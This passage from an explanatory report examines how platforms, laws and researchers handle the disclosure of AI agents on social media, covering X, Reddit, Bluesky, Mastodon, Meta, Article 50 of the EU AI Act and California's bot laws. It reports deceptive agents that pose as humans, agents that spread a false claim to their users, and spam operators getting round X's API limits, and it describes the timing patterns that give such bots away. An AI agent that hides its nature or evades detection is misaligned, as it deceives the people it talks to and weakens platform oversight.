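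X now enforces part of this in software. Since 23 February 2026, a program can reply to a post through the API only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts, as the technology writer Cubbins reported. The limit applies only to replies, and it covers the Free, Basic, Pro and pay-per-use plans but not Enterprise customers or public utility apps. It still applied at the end of August, according to OpenTweet (2026), a company that sells a posting tool. X also restricts quoting through the API to Enterprise plans (*Create or Edit Post*), so customers on ordinary plans can't quote a post instead of replying to it.

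The limit changes what a count of agent-to-agent replies on X measures. An agent on an ordinary plan can no longer use the API to start an exchange by replying to another agent, because the other agent has to mention or quote it first. If such replies fell after 23 February, the limit would be a more likely cause than a change in the agents. A study that spans that date should analyse the two periods separately or use Enterprise accounts as a comparison group.

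Automated replies continued anyway. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. The evidence points to late July, although some sources say April. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) appeared on 25 July, and *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) described the sweep a day later. The April date probably comes from an earlier purge. According to Social Media Today, Bier said on 9 April that X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute. At that rate, X would have suspended 42,000 accounts in under three and a half hours, so the two figures describe different operations.

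Cubbins had expected scripts that reply to popular posts to stop working after February. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that some of the accounts X removed in July had found another way to post spam replies, using X's own Grok. One operator had changed methods 40 times in six months. Bier said that most of the accounts posted about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotions from AI companies, and that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated. Outsiders can't check either claim without a list of the accounts.

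### Reddit's labels and checks

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its new rules on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Since 31 March, permitted automated accounts have carried a profile label, which is "Developer Platform App" for programs built on Reddit's own developer platform and "App" for the rest. Operators can register their accounts, but Reddit also identifies some itself (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Reddit encourages operators to use separate accounts for automation and personal posts, which would help researchers who classify whole accounts.

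The labels used to appear on the apps' content but now appear on their profiles. A crawler that stores only posts and comments may therefore have labels from before April but none after, which would make it look as if declared bots had disappeared.

Reddit may ask a user to prove that they are human if their account seems automated, and may restrict the account if it fails the check. Social Media Today quoted Huffman as saying that these checks "will be rare". The options include passkeys, which unlock an account with a device's fingerprint reader, face scan or PIN, as well as biometric checks and government ID services run by other companies. Huffman prefers tools that don't tell Reddit who the person is or tell the other company which Reddit account they use.

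These checks can't establish who writes the posts, because an operator can unlock a passkey and then let the agent continue. Across the site, Reddit focuses on whether a person is behind the account, and it lets each community set its own standards for AI-written text. Ines's polished objection could therefore be acceptable in one community and break the rules in another.

An operator may also avoid the check altogether. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that upvotes cost $0.02 each, and that about 20 of them, or 40 cents' worth, can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. A post with 20 votes, published from an old account that someone has bought, may not look suspicious enough to trigger a check. Novaknown also reports that advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue last quarter, which gives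 the company a reason to keep the site human but also to avoid counting its bots too carefully.

Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day. Shrivastava (2026), in *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*, describes these as accounts involved in bot-driven spam and harmful activity, so the figure isn't a count of LLM agents. It is also weak evidence of how many bots remain, because if a spammer's script registers a new account whenever Reddit removes one, a single operation can produce thousands of removals without ever having more than a few active accounts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, reports that Reddit's updated AI systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day.

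### Bluesky, Mastodon and Meta

Bluesky's label is voluntary, and users can filter out accounts that carry it. In January, Bluesky's developer guidelines classed as spam any automated follow, like, reply or other interaction that would notify a user. Taken literally, this would forbid much of what well-known agents such as Void do, even if they carry the label. A labeled agent may therefore be breaking another rule, which gives its operator a reason not to label it.

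Mastodon is a network of independently run servers. Users can mark their own accounts as automated in the settings, and the mark appears in a public data field named "bot", so researchers can collect it without interpreting profile text. Some servers require bots to have the mark and others don't, so the share of marked bots in a sample may depend more on which servers it covers than on how honest operators are.

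Meta has a label for AI-generated profiles and reduces the reach of accounts and content that should have a label but don't. This gives operators a reason to comply. It also makes it harder to compare the audiences of labelled and unlabelled agents, since unlabelled agents might get fewer views only because Meta penalised them.

In November 2026, X was also testing more detailed content labels, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). The system detects AI-made posts and explains how AI was used and why it flagged the post. X hopes that people who dispute a label will help it improve the system. Hutchinson warns that false positives could annoy creators. Because these labels are a detector's output, they can't serve as ground truth for another detector.

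### What European and Californian law require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under its first paragraph, if an AI system is intended to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The provider is whoever develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name.

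The second paragraph requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The fourth paragraph requires deployers, who use a system under their own authority, to disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They needn't disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

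The European Commission began work in 2025 on guidelines for Article 50 and on a voluntary code of practice. The code covers marking and labelling content, so it is little help in deciding whether an account needs a label.

It is also unclear how these duties apply to an agent that someone builds at home from OpenClaw and an outside company's model. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules, but not from Article 50. Tomas might count as a provider if he puts the agent into service under his own name. Mara told her agent to write about a matter of public interest, but she may not count as a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. If she has a stall in the market, her campaign might count as professional. Courts or regulators will have to settle such cases.

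California passed its bot disclosure law in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. The law forbids using a bot to deceive a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions "are not the result of a person", so an account on which a person writes a quarter of the posts may not count as a bot. The law has no penalty of its own, but public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law.

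Two more California laws took effect in 2026. The companion chatbot law, which applies from January, requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. The AI Transparency Act, which applies from August, requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio. The requirement does not cover text. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the information in any such marks that come with a post. Neither law would cover most of what an agent writes in a thread.

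| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of a system meant to interact with people | The people it interacts with | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates content | Anyone with a tool that detects the mark | The same |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer that publishes deepfakes or text on public matters | The audience | The same |
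| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot deceptively to sell or to sway a vote | The person in California | Up to $2,500 per violation, under another law |
| California's companion chatbot law | Operator of a companion chatbot | Its users | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider of a large image, video or audio generator | Anyone who checks the file | $5,000 per violation per day |

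For small companies, the AI Act's maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### When one machine addresses another

None of these laws requires an agent to identify itself to another agent. Article 50(1) protects "natural persons", and California's bot law applies when a bot communicates with "another person". The machine-readable marks in Article 50(2) come closest, because a program could detect them in any generated text, including text meant for another agent. But a social media reply may be too short to hold a reliable mark, and rewording can remove it.

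Someone who only reads a public exchange between two agents may not be interacting with either one, so Article 50(1) might not help them. Article 50(4) might, because it covers text that a deployer publishes to inform the public, even if the text is formally a reply to a bot.

An agent can also pass a deception on to a person. If Tomas later asks his agent about the bridge, it may repeat the figure of 40 lost stalls from its notes, and he may believe it without ever encountering Mara's agent.

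Platform labels work better here because an account keeps its label no matter who it talks to. Other agents can read Bluesky's automation label or Mastodon's "bot" field, and their operators could tell them to reply less often to labelled accounts, much as Void's settings allow for listed accounts. This would shorten loops between declared agents but wouldn't affect undeclared ones.

### How many operators comply

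The AI agent astral100 reports that 59% of the Bluesky agents it tracks carry a label. This is the only available figure, and astral100 doesn't explain how it found the agents or how many it tracks. Labelled agents are easy to find with a search, but someone has to suspect an unlabelled one first. If astral100 had found 90% of all labelled agents but only 20% of unlabelled ones, the true share with a label would be 24%. If it had searched mainly for unlabelled agents, and had found 60% of them but only 30% of labelled ones, the true share would be 74%.

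One operator running many accounts could also distort the figure. In another article, astral100 mentions the Dead Internet Collective, which runs 82 accounts that it openly labels as AI. If astral100 had tracked 200 agents, 118 (59%) might have been labelled. If those included all 82 of the group's accounts, only 36 of the remaining 118 agents would be labelled, or 31%. Counting operators instead of accounts would avoid this. Because astral100 is developing a labelling tool, it has an interest in the question. It acknowledges that it also carries the label itself and benefits if platforms treat labelled agents well.

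Bluesky user surfdude29 asked undeclared bots to add the label. Of the three accounts that astral100 names, Askew-AI complied within hours, while Promptslinger and Alexavee.me did not. Three accounts are too few to estimate a compliance rate, but this test has an advantage over counting labels because someone had identified each account as a bot before anyone knew whether it would comply.

The evidence that the other two are automated is fairly strong. In 58% of Promptslinger's 3,265 posts, the account liked a post, followed its author and replied within the same second. It was also inactive for the same six hours every day. Alexavee.me, which had more than 5,000 followers and presented itself as a woman with political opinions, tended to post six to ten seconds after the start of a minute, as a scheduled program would if it had to wait for a language model. These patterns are better evidence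 that the accounts were automated than that they used a language model, although the wording of Promptslinger's posts also suggested that it used one.

Some operators disclose their bots in a way that software can't easily read. ComradeClaw, an account that posts about workers' cooperatives, calls itself an autonomous bot in its bio but doesn't use the platform's bot label. Researchers who counted only labels would class it as undeclared, and a user who filters out labelled bots would still see it. Researchers should search profile text as well as the label field and report the two counts separately.

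Declaring a bot can also have drawbacks. Bluesky's moderators suspended Amebo, a labelled bot that answered questions about a conference, on its first day. They gave no explanation and later restored the account. Promptslinger and Alexavee.me were still active when astral100 wrote. One case can't show that Bluesky suspends labelled bots more often, but an operator who has heard of it may be less willing to add a label.

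Platforms can change this calculation by penalising bots that hide. For example, an agent might lose 20% of its audience if it carries a label, because some users filter out labelled accounts, and 80% if it is caught without one. It would then keep more of its audience on average by hiding, unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 25%. Meta's reduced reach for unlabelled accounts is a penalty of this kind, but it works only if Meta finds enough of them. A larger penalty would also do more harm to people whom a platform mistakes for bots.

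### Labels as ground truth

Disclosure labels are a free source of ground truth, and they are usually correct because few people would mark their own account as a bot. But an account without a label may still be an agent, and labeled agents may differ from unlabeled ones.

The stricter detector from the base-rate example had a precision of 79% when 2% of accounts were agents. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 180 agents and 49 people. If 59% of those agents carry a label, a researcher who treats every unlabelled account as human would count the other 74 as false positives and measure a precision of only 46%.

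Recall, by contrast, can be overestimated. If the detector catches 90% of labelled agents but only 30% of hidden ones, its true recall is about 65%, yet a test on labelled agents would give 90%. This error is likely because an operator who declares an agent has no reason to disguise its timing, wording or profile. A classifier may also learn to recognise the word "bot" in bios, so researchers should remove the label and any such wording before training it.

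Reddit labels some accounts after identifying them itself, so part of its [App] list is a detector's output. Accounts that their operators registered would make a better test set, if Reddit could say which they were. Labels change over time, so researchers should record when each account had one. Accounts that added a label only after someone asked, such as Askew-AI, are especially useful because their earlier posts show how an agent behaves before its operator discloses it.

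### A label doesn't make an account harmless

The account Curation Lab has a bot label and describes itself as an autonomous AI agent. It searches Bluesky for art hashtags and posts a critique every two minutes, usually some praise followed by a minor suggestion, and publishes each critique twice. For example, it said the lighting in Gisèle Freund's portrait of Frida Kahlo could be more dramatic. The account's website sells passes for crypto collectibles, and astral100 thinks the purpose of the critiques is to collect artists as potential customers.

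The label is accurate but doesn't reveal any of this. Artists who receive a critique still get unwanted comments, and they learn that a program wrote the comments but not what its operator wants. Naming the operator would help more, because the artists could complain and a researcher could look for the operator's other accounts. X's rule against unsolicited replies would cover this case better than a label does.

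### Whether labels change what people believe or do

The most relevant experiment is in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), which showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw one saying that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds or whether they would share the message.

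*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the article without human help, and the label had less effect when they learned that this was wrong. These results don't necessarily conflict with the previous study, because readers can judge an argument by its reasons but have to take a news headline partly on trust.

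Disclosure can have a much larger effect on what people do. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced purchases by almost 80%. In a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people played a repeated game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than people did, but lost that advantage when players knew they were playing a bot.

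These experiments ensured that participants noticed the disclosure. On a social platform, the label may appear only on a profile that few readers open, so its effect is probably smaller. The persuasion study also labelled messages, not accounts, and a label that someone sees every day on the same account might have a different effect.

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled posts. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false ones without warnings. If automation labels work the same way, each labelled bot could make undeclared bots more convincing. A researcher could test this on a closed copy of a forum by labelling none, half or all of its agents at random, then asking volunteers which unlabelled accounts they think are people.

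### The case for compulsory labels and checks

Voluntary disclosure mainly identifies the operators who have the least to hide. A legal duty to disclose would let regulators act against any operator exposed by an investigation, even if the bot had never sold anything or mentioned an election. It would also settle the question of consent more clearly. Arguments about the Zurich team's undeclared accounts could rest only on the forum's rules and research ethics, but a general disclosure law might have made those accounts illegal.

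Compulsory labels don't solve the detection problem, because someone still has to find the operators who ignore them. This is the main argument for requiring proof of a person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes digital certificates that let people show a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person only one, to limit how many accounts one operator can run. A person could still lend a credential to an agent, but limiting the number of accounts may matter more than keeping every machine-written post off a platform.

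The first objection is privacy. The issuer of a credential has to confirm that the applicant is a distinct person, and some methods require a face scan or an official document. Separating the issuer from the platform reduces the risk, but people have to trust that the two don't share data. Reddit would rather avoid government ID, but age verification laws may require it in countries such as the UK and Australia, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

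People may also fear losing their anonymity, even when the system is secure. Someone who posts about an abusive partner or a government may leave the site to avoid being exposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected to an early draft of California's bot law because it would have made platforms act on reports of suspected bots. Anonymous speakers might then have had to reveal their identities to prove that they were human. Legislators removed that requirement.

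False accusations have already happened on a large scale. In March 2026, a fault at X suspended many accounts. According to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026), Bier said that X had restored 99% of them. The remaining 1% could only appeal, since X forbids suspended users to open new accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) adds that some people had spent days or weeks appealing. April's purge also caught people's second accounts, including some used privately to follow adult content, according to a WIRED report summarised in Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*. An account that likes and bookmarks but never posts can easily look like a bot, and its owner may be unwilling to explain it.

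Checking only suspicious accounts limits this harm. Suppose a site has 10 million accounts, of which 1% are agents, and a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of people. The site would check 90,000 agents and 49,500 people. If one person in ten can't or won't complete the check, 4,950 people would lose access, compared with 990,000 if the site checked everyone. Checking everyone would also reach the 10,000 agents the detector missed, but their operators could pass the check themselves.

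On these numbers, universal verification is hard to justify as a way of finding agents. A duty to label automated accounts and name their operators places no burden on people who don't run any, provided that platforms don't treat a missing label as proof of a violation. For accounts that look automated, a platform could offer several ways to prove that a person is present, keep the account visible until someone has reviewed an appeal, and publish how many of its suspensions it reversed. The number of reversals would also give researchers a rough lower limit on the platform's false positives, which the removal totals from X and Reddit don't provide.
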